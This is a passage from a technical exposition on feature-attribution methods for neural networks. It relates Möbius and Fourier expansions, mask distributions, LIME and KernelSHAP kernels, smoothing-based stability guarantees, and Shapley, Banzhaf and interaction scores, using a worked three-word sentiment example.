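### From sparse conjunctions to sparse parities

Computing all the Möbius coefficients by inclusion-exclusion requires all 2^n model outputs. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues present the sparse Möbius transform, an algorithm that needs far fewer outputs if only K coefficients are nonzero.

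The algorithm runs the network on a restricted family of masks, such as those that always keep "fails" and vary only the other two words. The four scores are then −3 with neither word, 2 with "never", −1 with "impress" and 4 with both. Applying inclusion-exclusion to these scores gives −3 for the empty set, 5 for A, 2 for C and 0 for AC. Each result is the sum of two original coefficients, one for the set without B and one for the same set with B, because B is present in every mask. For example, the 5 is m(A) + m(AB) = −1 + 6.

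To find sums that contain only one nonzero coefficient, the algorithm repeats the runs with further features removed. A lone coefficient vanishes if its set contains the removed feature and stays the same otherwise. Removing "fails" leaves the 2 unchanged, so it belongs to C alone, and reduces the −3 to 0, so it belongs to B. The 5 changes to −1, which could not happen with a lone coefficient, so that sum must contain more than one nonzero coefficient.

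With several such families of masks, the algorithm subtracts each coefficient it has identified from the other sums that contain it. This leaves more sums with a single unknown, and the algorithm repeats the process until no such sums remain.

The number of runs grows in proportion to K × n if the nonzero sets are spread at random over all subsets, and to K × t × log n if no set has more than t features. The algorithm reduces the number of runs by using group testing, a technique first proposed for finding the few infected soldiers in a large group by pooling their blood samples. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 100 nonzero coefficients, the algorithm recovered the function exactly from roughly 10^5 of the 10^301 masks.

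Its surrogates for two real models, BERT on film reviews and a tree-based model on breast cancer data, had a higher R² than the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf scores, which are single-feature summaries. On multiple-choice questions, the gain over the best single-feature surrogate was small, probably because one sentence usually contained the answer.

These guarantees depend on assumptions that explanations tend to violate. The proofs place the nonzero sets at random, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that words in a strong pair are likely to appear together in important triples too. The proofs make an even more optimistic assumption about noise, that the error in each sum has a fixed variance. But a sum indexed by j of the varied features combines 2^j network outputs, so if the outputs had independent errors of variance σ², the error in the sum would have variance 2^j σ².

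Several of the same researchers changed basis a year later in *SPEX*. Kang and colleagues report that the Möbius algorithm fails in practice because its non-orthogonal basis amplifies noise. They do not test the algorithm, so this explanation rests on algebra rather than a measured comparison. Their method estimates a sparse parity expansion, then converts the finished surrogate into conjunctions.

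Conversion alone does not reduce noise, because estimating all 2^n Fourier coefficients and converting them gives exactly the same noisy m(S) as calculating it directly. Discarding small parity terms before converting does reduce it. If L of the remaining sets contain S, and their coefficients are estimated from all masks, the converted coefficient has variance 4^|S| L σ²/2^n. With twenty features, a pair and L = 10, this is about 0.00015σ², compared with 4σ² for the direct calculation. However, the discarded terms bias the converted coefficient.

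Kang and colleagues also observe that, up to a fixed degree, regression on parity terms typically gives a higher R² than regression on conjunctions. Both sets of terms span the same functions, so ordinary least squares with enough data would produce the same surrogate from either. The difference probably comes from the penalty these regressions place on large coefficients, which favours different functions in different bases.

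### Which terms people can read

The main argument for conjunctions is that anyone can understand a condition such as "never" and "fails" both being present. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes a stronger claim, that conjunctions with large coefficients are concepts that the network encodes. (He is not the Zhang whose paper on the efficiency–consistency trade-off appeared earlier.) In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) give the example of "green hand", which means a beginner only when both words are present. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a visual example, a dog's snout made up of the nose, tongue and cheek. They argue that the network as a whole can encode this conjunction without having a neuron for it.

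Part of the support for this view is a theorem that the coefficients reproduce the output on every mask. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this universal matching in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. The theorem restates the equation v(S) = Σ m(T), which, like the parity expansion, holds even for a table of random numbers, so it is no evidence that networks compute with conjunctions. The group also has separate proofs that few conjunctions are large under certain conditions.

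Li and Zhang recognise the difficulty and ask whether m(S) might be merely a mathematical transformation. They test whether the large coefficients are few, recur across inputs and networks, and consistently favour the same class. Trained networks generally pass, except in a few extreme cases. These tests provide better evidence than exact matching, because a random table of v would fail them. They still don't single out conjunctions, since two inputs with similar tables of v have similar coefficients in any basis. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) concedes that no theory ensures that these units match human concepts.

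Disjunctions make the problem concrete. Chen and colleagues use them alongside conjunctions: an OR term on S is 1 if *at least one* feature in S is present. Swapping "present" and "absent" turns one kind into the other, up to sign and a constant, so every v also has an exact expansion in OR terms. For the example it is

v = 5A + 5B + 2C − 8(A or B) − 2(B or C) + 2(A or B or C)

The single-word weights are now 5, 5 and 2, the same as occlusion's scores, because this expansion starts from the full phrase. "Never" has a weight of −1 in the conjunction expansion, where "never and fails" adds 6, but +5 in the disjunction expansion, where "never or fails" subtracts 8. Both expansions have six readable terms and match all eight masks, so we can't use readability or exactness to tell which one the network actually uses.

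Allowing both kinds of term gives nearly twice as many coefficients as outputs, so the outputs no longer determine the coefficients uniquely. Chen and colleagues searched for the sparsest mixture for one BERT model and one sentence, starting from two different initial settings. Only 21% of the 100 largest terms were the same in both results. They address this by preferring terms that several networks share, which adds a criterion that can't be derived from the original network's outputs.

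The case for reading parity terms directly is weaker. In the −1/+1 code that Zhang and colleagues use, x_i x_j is +1 when both features are present and also when both are absent, so the term 1.75x_A x_B adds as much to the score of an empty phrase as to that of "never fails". A three-feature term is even harder to read, because it is +1 when all three features are present, −1 when exactly two are, and +1 again when only one is. Zhang and colleagues choose this basis partly because terms such as x_i x_j and x_i x_j x_k "are easy to understand", which is true of z_i z_j but not of the terms they use.

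The Fourier and standard polynomial bases are not always interchangeable, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as equivalent. They are equivalent when the list of terms includes every term up to a given degree, but not for another list Zhang and colleagues suggest, which contains single features, pairs, and one four-feature term such as x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4. In the 0/1 code, that four-feature term expands to include conjunctions of three features, each with a coefficient of −8, which are not on the list.

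A Fourier coefficient can have a simple interpretation even when its term does not. The 1.75 is a quarter of 7, the average interaction between "never" and "fails", and a reader can use that 7 without knowing about parity. The conjunction form makes it easier to predict the score of a particular shortened phrase by hand, because the reader only adds up the terms whose words all remain.

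## Which subsets count: the choice of mask distribution

Every R² so far has given all masks equal weight. A surrogate with only a few terms can't match v on every mask, so the weights determine where its errors fall. Let μ(z) be the weight on mask z, with the weights adding up to 1. The best surrogate on a chosen list of terms is then the function g that minimises

Σ_z μ(z) (v(z) − g(z))²

R² is 1 minus this error divided by the variance of v under the same weights. An analyst must choose μ before "the best linear approximation" of a network is well defined.

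In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) formalize this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Every class of surrogates has an unavoidable error, which is the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any member achieves. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood of an input, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least this large. To prove this, they take an input where the surrogate's error is largest and build a neighbourhood that contains it.

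Any linear surrogate for "never fails to impress" has an absolute error of at least 2 on some mask. On the four masks that keep "impress", the pair difference for "never" and "fails" is 8, but it is 0 for any linear function. The surrogate's absolute errors on those four masks must therefore add up to at least 8, so at least one of them is 2 or more.

If v is a sum of the listed terms, the unavoidable error is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. Fitting the surrogate with any weighting that gives every mask positive weight then recovers v exactly, so the choice among these weightings matters only when the surrogate leaves out terms that v contains.

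### The kernels of LIME and KernelSHAP

Han and colleagues show that LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all fit a linear function by squared error, each over a different distribution of masks. LIME weights a mask by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the full input and σ² sets the width of the neighbourhood. This kernel is meant to make the explanation local by giving more weight to masks with few deletions.

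At LIME's default settings, the kernel has very little effect on the scores. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* treats LIME's scores as a linear function of the 2^n outputs and compares that function with the one an unweighted fit gives. For inputs of 10 to 25 features, the two are nearly identical at the default kernel widths for images, text and tables. As σ² approaches zero, LIME's scores instead approach those of occlusion, although the evidence for this limit is numerical and not a proof.

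LIME's default kernels barely favour masks that keep more features. The cosine distance D between the full input and a mask that keeps k of n features is 1 − √(k/n), so a mask that keeps half the features has D = 0.29. Its weight is 99.7% of the full input's with the default σ² of 25 for text, and 71% with the default of 0.25 for images. With 100 features, there are about 10^29 masks that keep 50 and only one that keeps them all, so a 29% reduction in weight makes little difference. The image kernel raises the average number of features kept from 50 to about 50.4. This assumes that LIME draws every mask equally often before applying the kernel; a sampler that favours some masks adds its own weighting.

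Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, object that LIME's kernel is a heuristic choice. They derive the weights for which the linear fit returns Shapley values. For a mask that keeps k of n features, the Shapley kernel is

π(k) = (n − 1) / [(n choose k) · k · (n − k)]

The formula divides by zero for the empty mask and the full mask, so both have infinite weight. In a regression, the surrogate must therefore match v exactly on those two masks, which is how KernelSHAP achieves efficiency. In practice, Lundberg and Lee avoid the infinite weights by using these two equalities to eliminate two unknowns.

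There are (n choose k) masks of size k, so their total weight is (n − 1)/(k(n − k)). This total is greatest when almost all features are present or almost all are absent. The table compares five weightings for an input with 100 features.

| Weighting | Features kept | Share of weight on masks that keep 40–60 | Share on masks that keep 99 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50 ± 5 | 96% | about 10^−28 |
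| LIME's default for images | 50.4 ± 5 | 96% | about 10^−28 |
| Shapley kernel, excluding the two exact masks | 1 to 99 | 8% | 10% |
| Each feature kept with probability 0.95 | 95 ± 2 | almost none | 4% |
| Full input and single deletions, equally weighted | 99 or 100 | none | 100% |

### What a good fit to uniform masks leaves open

Suppose a surrogate for a 100-word review has an R² of 0.99 under uniform masks. If we change v on the full review and on all 100 single-word deletions so that the surrogate's error on each is a thousand standard deviations, R² falls by less than 10^−22, because those 101 masks have so little weight. A surrogate with an R² of 0.99 can therefore have very large errors on the review the user asked about, or on the effect of deleting one word from it.

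A three-word phrase is less extreme, because a uniformly random mask keeps all three words with probability 1/8. Different weights still produce very different linear surrogates. The last column of this table gives R² over the full phrase and its three single-word deletions, weighted equally.

| Masks used for the fit | Weights on "never", "fails", "impress" | Prediction for the full phrase (v = 4) | R², uniform masks | R², near the full phrase |
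|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Shapley kernel | 1.67, 0.67, 1.67 | 4 | −0.43 | −0.67 |
| Full phrase and single deletions | 5, 5, 2 | 4 | −2.72 | 1 |

A negative R² means the surrogate has larger errors than a constant equal to the mean of v. The surrogate built from single deletions is exact near the full phrase, but it predicts −8 for the empty phrase, whose actual score is 0.

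The Shapley surrogate matches the model's output on the full phrase exactly but does badly under both tests. With three features, the Shapley kernel gives the same weight to all six masks between empty and full, so the fit differs from the uniform one only because it must also match the model on the empty and full masks. This requirement hardly changes the word weights, but it makes the surrogate's average prediction 1.75 too high. Efficiency on one input is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on its neighbours.

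There are still good reasons to use uniform masks. They keep the parity terms orthonormal, which has the advantages described earlier, and they reveal features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a review contains two phrases of praise, either of which is enough for a positive classification. Deleting either phrase alone doesn't change the classification, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Under uniform masks, each phrase changes the classification in the half of contexts where the other is absent.

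*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* compares how much errors in v can change the scores under different scoring rules. It covers rules that treat features symmetrically and always give each feature a score between its smallest and largest effects. For each rule, it finds the largest possible ratio of the change in the scores to the overall size of the errors in the 2^n outputs (the square root of the sum of their squares). Averaging each feature's effect over uniform masks gives the smallest worst-case ratio, 2/2^(n/2), and occlusion gives the largest, √(n + 1). With twenty features, these are about 0.002 and 4.6.

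Uniform averaging has that advantage when the total error is limited. If instead each output may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, the paper's bound on the change in the scores is the same for uniform averaging, occlusion and Shapley values. Uniform averaging therefore protects well against scattered errors, but by this bound it has no advantage against a bias that affects every masked input, such as the skew towards "crossword puzzle" in blacked-out photographs.

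### Keeping each feature with probability p

We can move between these extremes simply by keeping each feature independently with probability p. Setting p = 1/2 gives uniform masks. With 100 features and p = 0.99, about 37% of the masks keep every feature and another 37% drop exactly one.

When p differs from 1/2, a feature's ±1 code no longer averages to zero, which is why the parity terms stop being orthonormal. Subtracting the mean of z_i and dividing by its standard deviation repairs this:

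φ_i = (z_i − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Each φ_i has mean 0 and variance 1. For a set S, the p-biased basis function φ_S is the product of φ_i over the features in S. Because the φ_i are independent, the average of φ_S φ_T is the product of the averages for each feature. Any feature in only one of the two sets contributes an average of 0, so the whole product averages to 0 unless S = T. At p = 1/2, φ_i equals x_i and the basis reduces to the parity basis.

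The earlier results on coefficients, truncation and variance therefore carry over, with averages taken over the p-biased masks. A single feature's coefficient is √(p(1 − p)) times its average effect over masks of the other features. Multiplying the coefficient by φ_i cancels the square root, so the weight on z_i in the best linear surrogate is the feature's average effect.

The conjunction expansion makes this effect easy to calculate. Adding "never" to the phrase changes the score by −1 + 6z_B − 2z_C + 2z_B z_C. Replacing each z by its average p gives

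average effect of "never" = −1 + 4p + 2p²

| p | "never" | "fails" | "impress" | R² of the best linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.58 | −2.38 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 4.22 | 4.02 | 1.82 | 0.87 |

"Never" counts against the film when p is below about 0.22 and in its favour when p is higher. Neither sign is an error, because "never" usually appears without "fails" when p is low and with it when p is high. The effect approaches the Möbius coefficient, −1, as p goes to 0 and the occlusion score, 5, as p goes to 1. The Shapley value averages the effect over all p from 0 to 1, which gives 1.67 here.

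In the R² column, the linear surrogate looks accurate at p = 0.9 and poor at p = 0.5, even though the average interaction between "never" and "fails" is larger at 0.9 (7.8, against 7). This happens because the squared coefficient on k features includes the factor (p(1 − p))^k. Each extra feature in a term multiplies this factor by 0.25 at p = 0.5, but only by 0.09 at p = 0.9. Masks with few deletions seldom remove both members of a pair, so interactions have little effect on the variance. A high R² for a linear surrogate at p = 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a network's features don't interact, and two R² values are comparable only if both use the same p.

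### Any distribution, including dependent features

Deleting features independently is often unnatural. An analyst may want to remove neighbouring image patches together, or keep "never fails" as a unit. Suppose that every mask in the running example either keeps both of those words or removes both. Only four masks remain, with scores of 0 for no words, 2 for "never fails", 2 for "impress" and 4 for the full phrase. The network is exactly linear on these masks, with "never fails" and "impress" each adding 2. The strong interaction disappears because no mask separates "never" from "fails".

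*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) extends the expansion to any distribution over n bits. The Hoeffding decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA, writes a function as a sum of parts, one for each set of variables. The part for a set S must be orthogonal to every function that depends only on a smaller subset of S, so it contains only what those subsets can't explain. The parts have a long-established formula when the variables are independent, but for dependent variables, earlier work defined them as the solution to an optimisation problem, without a general closed form.

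For binary variables, Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit basis. Let p_S(z) be the probability that the features in S have the present-or-absent pattern they have in z. The basis function is the parity term divided by that probability and by 2^|S|:

ψ_S(z) = χ_S(z) / (2^|S| p_S(z))

Dividing by p_S makes ψ_S orthogonal to any function h that depends only on a set T strictly inside S. Averaging ψ_S h over the distribution weights its value at each pattern on S by that pattern's probability, which cancels the p_S in the denominator and leaves an unweighted sum of χ_S h over all patterns on S. Flipping a feature that is in S but not in T reverses the sign of χ_S and leaves h unchanged, so the sum is zero.

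For uniform masks, p_S is 1/2^|S| and ψ_S is χ_S. For independent masks with p ≠ 1/2, ψ_S is the p-biased function up to a constant factor. Like *SPEX*, the paper uses the opposite sign convention for parities.

When features are not masked independently, the basis functions of two sets can be non-orthogonal if neither set contains the other. For instance, if two features are each present half the time, the inner product of their basis functions equals the correlation between their presence indicators. Without orthogonality, a coefficient is no longer a simple average, and the analyst has to solve for all the coefficients together by weighted least squares. The coefficients can also change when terms are added or removed.

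The full problem has 2^n unknowns. Ferrere and colleagues keep only sets of at most k features, which leaves on the order of n^k unknowns. For 80 features and k = 2, there are 3,241. They tested the method on a laptop, using six tabular datasets with 13 to 233 binary features. The models were tree ensembles and, on four of the datasets, small neural networks.

| Dataset | Features | Largest set, k | R², trees | R², neural network | Time for the neural network |
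|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea (protein variants) | 13 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.05 s |
| SGEMM | 40 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 37 s |
| GB1 (protein variants) | 80 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 122 s |
| avGFP (protein variants) | 233 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.65 s |

On the two remaining datasets, which had only tree models, single-feature terms gave R² values of 0.90 and 1.00. These results show that the calculation is practical, but they are not evidence about deletion masks, because each row of the data is a separate case, whereas a removal-based explanation compares masked versions of one input. The GB1 result also shows that pairs can leave a third of the variance unexplained.

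If every pattern has positive probability, the full expansion is unique and gives zero weight to any feature that the model doesn't use. This answers the objection that conditional sampling credits unused features. But a truncated expansion can still give weight to an unused feature if that feature correlates with an omitted interaction.

When some patterns never occur, the coefficients are not unique. In the phrase example, where "never" and "fails" always appear together, the weights −1 for "never", −3 for "fails" and 6 for the pair give the same predictions as 2 for "never" and 0 for the other two terms. Ferrere and colleagues choose among such solutions by penalising large coefficients, and they acknowledge that no canonical choice exists. Any analysis that uses a limited sample of masks for a large input has the same problem, because the sample omits nearly all of the 2^n patterns.

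### Random masking as smoothing

Random masks can also define a smoothed classifier, which averages the original network's outputs over many random deletions of the input's features. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that keeps each feature independently with probability λ. Features the analyst has already removed stay removed. A λ of 1 leaves the network unchanged, and a smaller λ means stronger smoothing.

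The effect on a conjunction term is simple. Let y_i be 1 if the random deletion keeps feature i and 0 otherwise. Smoothing replaces z_i with z_i y_i, and the y_i's are independent with mean λ, so

average of Π_{i in S} z_i y_i = λ^|S| Π_{i in S} z_i

Every Möbius coefficient m(S) therefore becomes λ^|S| m(S). For a parity term, the masked feature has code 2z_i y_i − 1, whose average is λx_i − (1 − λ). Multiplying these averages over S and expanding the product gives

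smoothed χ_S = Σ_{T⊆S} λ^|T| (−(1 − λ))^(|S|−|T|) χ_T

One parity term thus becomes a weighted sum of parity terms, one for each subset of S. For example, with λ = 0.9, x_A x_B becomes 0.81x_A x_B − 0.09x_A − 0.09x_B + 0.01. Jin and colleagues' formula has no minus signs because they code absent features as +1.

In the running example, smoothing with λ = 0.9 gives

−0.9A − 2.7B + 1.8C + 4.86AB − 1.62AC + 1.458ABC

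The full phrase now scores 2.9, the average of v over masks with p = 0.9, instead of 4. Deleting "never" lowers the smoothed score by 3.8, compared with 5 for the original network.

The difference between the bases comes from the kind of noise. Deletion can only turn a present feature into an absent one, and conjunctions also treat presence and absence asymmetrically. If noise instead flips each feature in either direction with probability (1 − ρ)/2, it multiplies the parity term on S by ρ^|S|.

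The p-biased basis is a partial compromise. Smoothing turns each function in the basis for p into the corresponding function in the basis for p/λ, multiplied by ((λ − p)/(1 − p))^(|S|/2). The probability changes from p to p/λ because keeping each feature with probability p/λ, and then keeping each remaining feature with probability λ, keeps each feature with probability p overall. The smoothed network's variance over masks that keep each feature with probability p/λ is therefore at most (λ − p)/(1 − p) times the original network's variance over masks that keep each feature with probability p.

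### Guarantees that an explanation is stable

Jin and colleagues use this algebra to study explanations that consist of a set of features, such as the top-scoring quarter. In one example, a vision transformer recognises a loggerhead turtle from only the image patches that LIME selects, but adding three more patches from the same photograph changes the prediction to "coral reef".

Soft stability concerns all sets that contain the explanation and at most r other features. The stability rate τ_r is the fraction of these sets on which the network predicts the same class as on the explanation alone. An explanation is hard stable at radius r if τ_r = 1, meaning that adding up to r features never changes the predicted class.

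This definition also involves a mask distribution. In the image experiments, an explanation has 49 of 196 patches, which leaves 147 to add. About 98% of the sets with up to three additions have exactly three, so τ_3 is almost entirely a rate for three additions. All of these masks leave about three quarters of the image missing, so a high τ_3 is evidence about masks near the explanation rather than near the intact image.

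Checking every set is usually impossible, but estimating the rate is easy. The algorithm draws N sets at random and calculates the fraction that preserve the prediction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent samples, ensures that the estimate is within ε of τ_r with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The experiments use ε = δ = 0.1, for which 150 sets are enough. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the input. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises it to about 15,000.

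For hard stability, Jin and colleagues also offer a sampling certificate that requires every sampled set to preserve the prediction. If all 150 sampled sets do, then with 90% confidence at most about 1.5% of the full collection of sets change the class. This is weaker than hard stability, because a sample can't rule out a rare exception.

Multiplicative smoothing (MuS), an earlier method, rules out exceptions, but only for a smoothed classifier. Each added feature survives random deletion with probability λ, so it can change a class probability by at most λ. If the two leading probabilities differ by g, their order can't reverse until more than g/(2λ) features are added to the explanation. Since g is at most 1, the certified radius is at most 1/(2λ), which is one feature at λ = 0.5 and two at λ = 0.25. Lowering λ raises this limit, but the stronger smoothing reduces accuracy.

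Jin and colleagues' theorem describes how smoothing affects the stability rate τ_r itself. Let γ be how much the score can change before the classifier's prediction changes. The probability that an addition changes the score by more than γ is at most the average absolute change divided by γ. That average is at most Q, a weighted sum of absolute Möbius coefficients, so τ_r is at least 1 − Q/γ. Smoothing multiplies the coefficient of each set S by λ^|S|, which is at most λ when S is non-empty, so the lower bound rises to 1 − λQ/γ.

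The published proof needs a correction because it counts only the conjunctions made up entirely of added features and omits those that join an added feature to one already in the explanation. For example, if the score is z_1 z_2 and the explanation contains only feature 1, adding feature 2 raises the score from 0 to 1 even though m({2}) = 0. Including the missing conjunctions makes Q larger but preserves the factor λ, since λ applies to them too.

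A more serious limitation is that the theorem holds γ fixed, whereas smoothing also changes the distance to the decision boundary. For example, a classifier might predict the class from the sign of a weighted sum of the z_i's with no constant. Smoothing multiplies this sum by λ on every mask, so no prediction changes and the stability rate stays the same. The theorem's improved lower bound therefore does not prove that smoothing makes a classifier more stable.

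The evidence for an improvement comes from experiments by Jin and colleagues, who tested a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 short texts. Sampling gave informative guarantees at far larger radii than MuS could. LIME and SHAP explanations of the image models had higher stability rates than those of two gradient-based methods, and all four methods beat random selections. On RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart.

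For smoothing, they used 200 photographs and 200 texts of at least 40 tokens, and averaged each prediction over 32 random deletions. Values of λ from 0.5 upwards generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for the ResNets. Accuracy fell more gradually for the transformers, which the researchers attribute to random masking during training. The test used random selections of a quarter of the features as explanations, so it shows that the smoothed networks' predictions change less when features are added, but it does not measure how much more stable LIME or SHAP explanations become.

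## Shapley, Banzhaf and interaction scores as sums of Fourier coefficients

Most users of removal-based explanations see one score per feature rather than a surrogate. The score is usually a Shapley value and sometimes a Banzhaf value. Both average a feature's marginal contribution, which is the change in v when the feature joins a set of other features. They differ only in how they weight those sets, and each is a simple sum of Fourier coefficients.

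### Two averages of marginal contributions

The Banzhaf value, which comes from a 1960s analysis of weighted voting, gives every set of other features the same weight:

Banzhaf(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) Σ_{S without i} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

For the Shapley value, imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order and recording the change in v when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. The number of features that arrive before i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1, so each size of set gets the same total weight:

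Shapley(i) = Σ_{S without i} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (n · (n−1 choose |S|))

These are the marginal contributions in "never fails to impress":

| Word | Joins no words | Joins one word | Joins both others | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | 5 or −3 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| fails | −3 | 3 or −3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| impress | 2 | 0 or 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

The Banzhaf value of "never" is the plain average of its four contributions. Its Shapley value is the average of −1, 1 and 5, where 1 is its mean contribution to the two one-word sets.

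Along any order, the changes add up to v(ABC) − v(∅) = 4. The three Shapley values therefore also add up to 4, which is the efficiency property. The Banzhaf values add up to 3.5.

Shapley values satisfy efficiency, but in exchange they depend more heavily on the empty input than Banzhaf values do. In a twenty-word review, v(∅) has a weight of magnitude 1/20 in each word's Shapley value and 1/524,288 in its Banzhaf value. If the output on a fully masked input is largely arbitrary, as Hase and colleagues argue it can be, this affects the Shapley values more.

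### From coefficients to scores

The coefficient on a single feature is half its average marginal contribution under uniform masks, so

Banzhaf(i) = 2f̂({i})

For the Shapley value, it is enough to score one parity term χ_S, because the score of a sum of functions is the sum of their scores. A feature outside S never changes χ_S and gets zero. The features in S all play the same role, so they get equal scores. By efficiency, those scores add up to the value of χ_S with every feature present minus its value with every feature absent, which is 1 − (−1)^|S|. This is 2 if S has an odd number of features and 0 if it has an even number. Each feature in S therefore gets 2/|S| or nothing, and

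Shapley(i) = 2 Σ f̂(S)/|S|, over the sets S that contain i and have odd size

For "never", the sum has two terms, 0.75 for the word itself and 0.25/3 for the triple, which gives 2 × 0.833 = 1.67. The sum excludes the large coefficient on "never fails", 1.75.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen's integral leads to the same formula. Suppose each feature arrives at an independent random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature i arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of i over masks that keep each other feature with probability p, averaged over p from 0 to 1.

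Write t = 2p − 1 for the mean of x_j when feature j is present with probability p. The average effect of i is then

2 Σ_{S containing i} f̂(S) t^(|S|−1)

As p runs from 0 to 1, t runs from −1 to 1. Over that range, t^(|S|−1) averages 1/|S| when |S| is odd and 0 when |S| is even, because the positive and negative values of an odd power cancel. For "never", the effect is 1.5 + 3t + 0.5t². The 3t term comes entirely from the pairs. It lowers the effect of "never" when few words are present, raises it when many are, and averages to 0.

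In the appendix to *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues express each of these scores in Fourier coefficients, deriving the Shapley formula through the Möbius coefficients. Their sign convention is the opposite of the one used here, so the factor in front is −2 instead of 2. The derivation includes this factor but the summary table omits it, so using the table as printed would give "never" a score of −0.83.

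### Two features that matter and score zero

The function v = x_1 x_2 equals +1 on the full input, −1 with either feature removed and +1 with both removed. A sentence with two negations can behave this way, since removing either one reverses the meaning and removing both restores it. Adding feature 1 changes the output by −2 when feature 2 is absent and by +2 when it is present. Both the Banzhaf and the Shapley value average these changes to zero, and the same holds for feature 2.

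A network with a constant output gives the same two zeros, so the scores can't distinguish a network that ignores both features from one whose output flips when either is removed. Shapley values have this limitation for every function of subsets, because adding or deleting terms of even degree never changes them. Deleting the three pair terms from the running example removes 72% of the variance but leaves the Shapley values at 1.67, 0.67 and 1.67. But in the altered function, removing "never" from the full phrase lowers the score by 2 instead of 5.

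Occlusion gives each feature in x_1 x_2 a score of 2, which seems better, but it gives the same scores to the additive function 2z_1 + 2z_2 − 3. The two functions match on the full input and on both single deletions. They differ only when both features are missing, where x_1 x_2 returns to +1 and the additive function falls to −3. A list with one score per feature doesn't show what happens when two features are removed together.

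The usual defence of the Shapley value rests on axioms. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, call it a principled framework because it is the only score that satisfies four of them:

- efficiency, which makes the scores add up to v on the full input minus v(∅);
- symmetry, which gives equal scores to features that contribute equally in every context;
- dummy, which gives zero to a feature that never changes the output;
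- linearity, which makes the score of a sum of functions the sum of their scores.

For x_1 x_2, efficiency and symmetry alone imply that both scores are zero. The outputs on the full and empty inputs are equal, so the scores must sum to zero by efficiency, and they are equal by symmetry. Avoiding the zeros therefore requires giving up efficiency or symmetry. One can defend the zeros on the grounds that the Shapley value divides the difference v(12) − v(∅) among the features, and here that difference is zero. The dummy axiom gives unused features a score of zero, but no axiom implies that a feature with a score of zero is unused.

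That reply is mathematically sound, but it implies that a feature with a score of zero can still matter. Most readers of an explanation will assume that it doesn't. If the two entries that decided a loan application both score zero, knowing that the scores divide a difference correctly doesn't help the applicant understand the decision.

A more constructive answer is to keep the axioms and report scores for groups of features as well.

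### Scores for pairs and larger sets

An interaction score for a set S of k features averages the k-way difference of v over contexts, just as a single-feature score averages the marginal contribution. Taking the k-way difference of the Fourier expansion deletes every term that does not contain all of S, and replaces the factors for S by 2^k. When each remaining feature is present with probability p, the average difference is

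2^k Σ_{R⊇S} f̂(R) t^(|R|−k)

The proposed scores differ mainly in how they average this expression over p. Some also need a limit d on the size of the sets that get a score.

| Score for a set of k features | How it weights p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | always 1/2 | 2^k f̂(S) |
| Shapley interaction | evenly from 0 to 1 | 2^k Σ f̂(R)/(\|R\|−k+1), over R ⊇ S with \|R\|−k even |
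| Shapley–Taylor, k < d | always 0 | m(S) = 2^k Σ (−1)^(\|R\|−k) f̂(R), over all R ⊇ S |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = d | density d(1−p)^(d−1) | 2^d Σ f̂(R) × average of t^(\|R\|−d), over all R ⊇ S |
| Faith-Shap, k = d | density proportional to (p(1−p))^(d−1) | same expression, but only terms with \|R\|−d even survive |

With k = 1, the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction formulas reduce to the Banzhaf and Shapley values. In one step of the *SPEX* derivation of the Shapley interaction index, the m(S) inside the sum should be m(T), the coefficient of each larger set.

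*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains that the Shapley–Taylor index also uses random orders. For a set S of the largest size, k, the index takes the k-way difference in the context of the features that precede every member of S, then averages over orders. The closed form in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) weights a context of |T| features by (k/n)/(n−1 choose |T|), and the density in the table produces the same weights. The first member of S tends to arrive early, so the index tends to use contexts with few features present. For pairs, the average p is 1/3.

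Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap start from a fit to v. Faith-Banzhaf is the best polynomial of degree d under uniform masks, which is the Fourier expansion cut off at degree d. Written in conjunctions, its coefficients are

Faith-Banzhaf(S) = 2^k Σ (−1)^(|R|−k) f̂(R), over R ⊇ S with |R| ≤ d

This is the formula for m(S) with the sum cut off at degree d. Faith-Shap is the best polynomial of degree d under the Shapley kernel. Its scores are

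m(S) + (−1)^(d−k) · k/(d+k) · (d choose k) · Σ [(|T|−1 choose d) / (|T|+d−1 choose d+k)] m(T)

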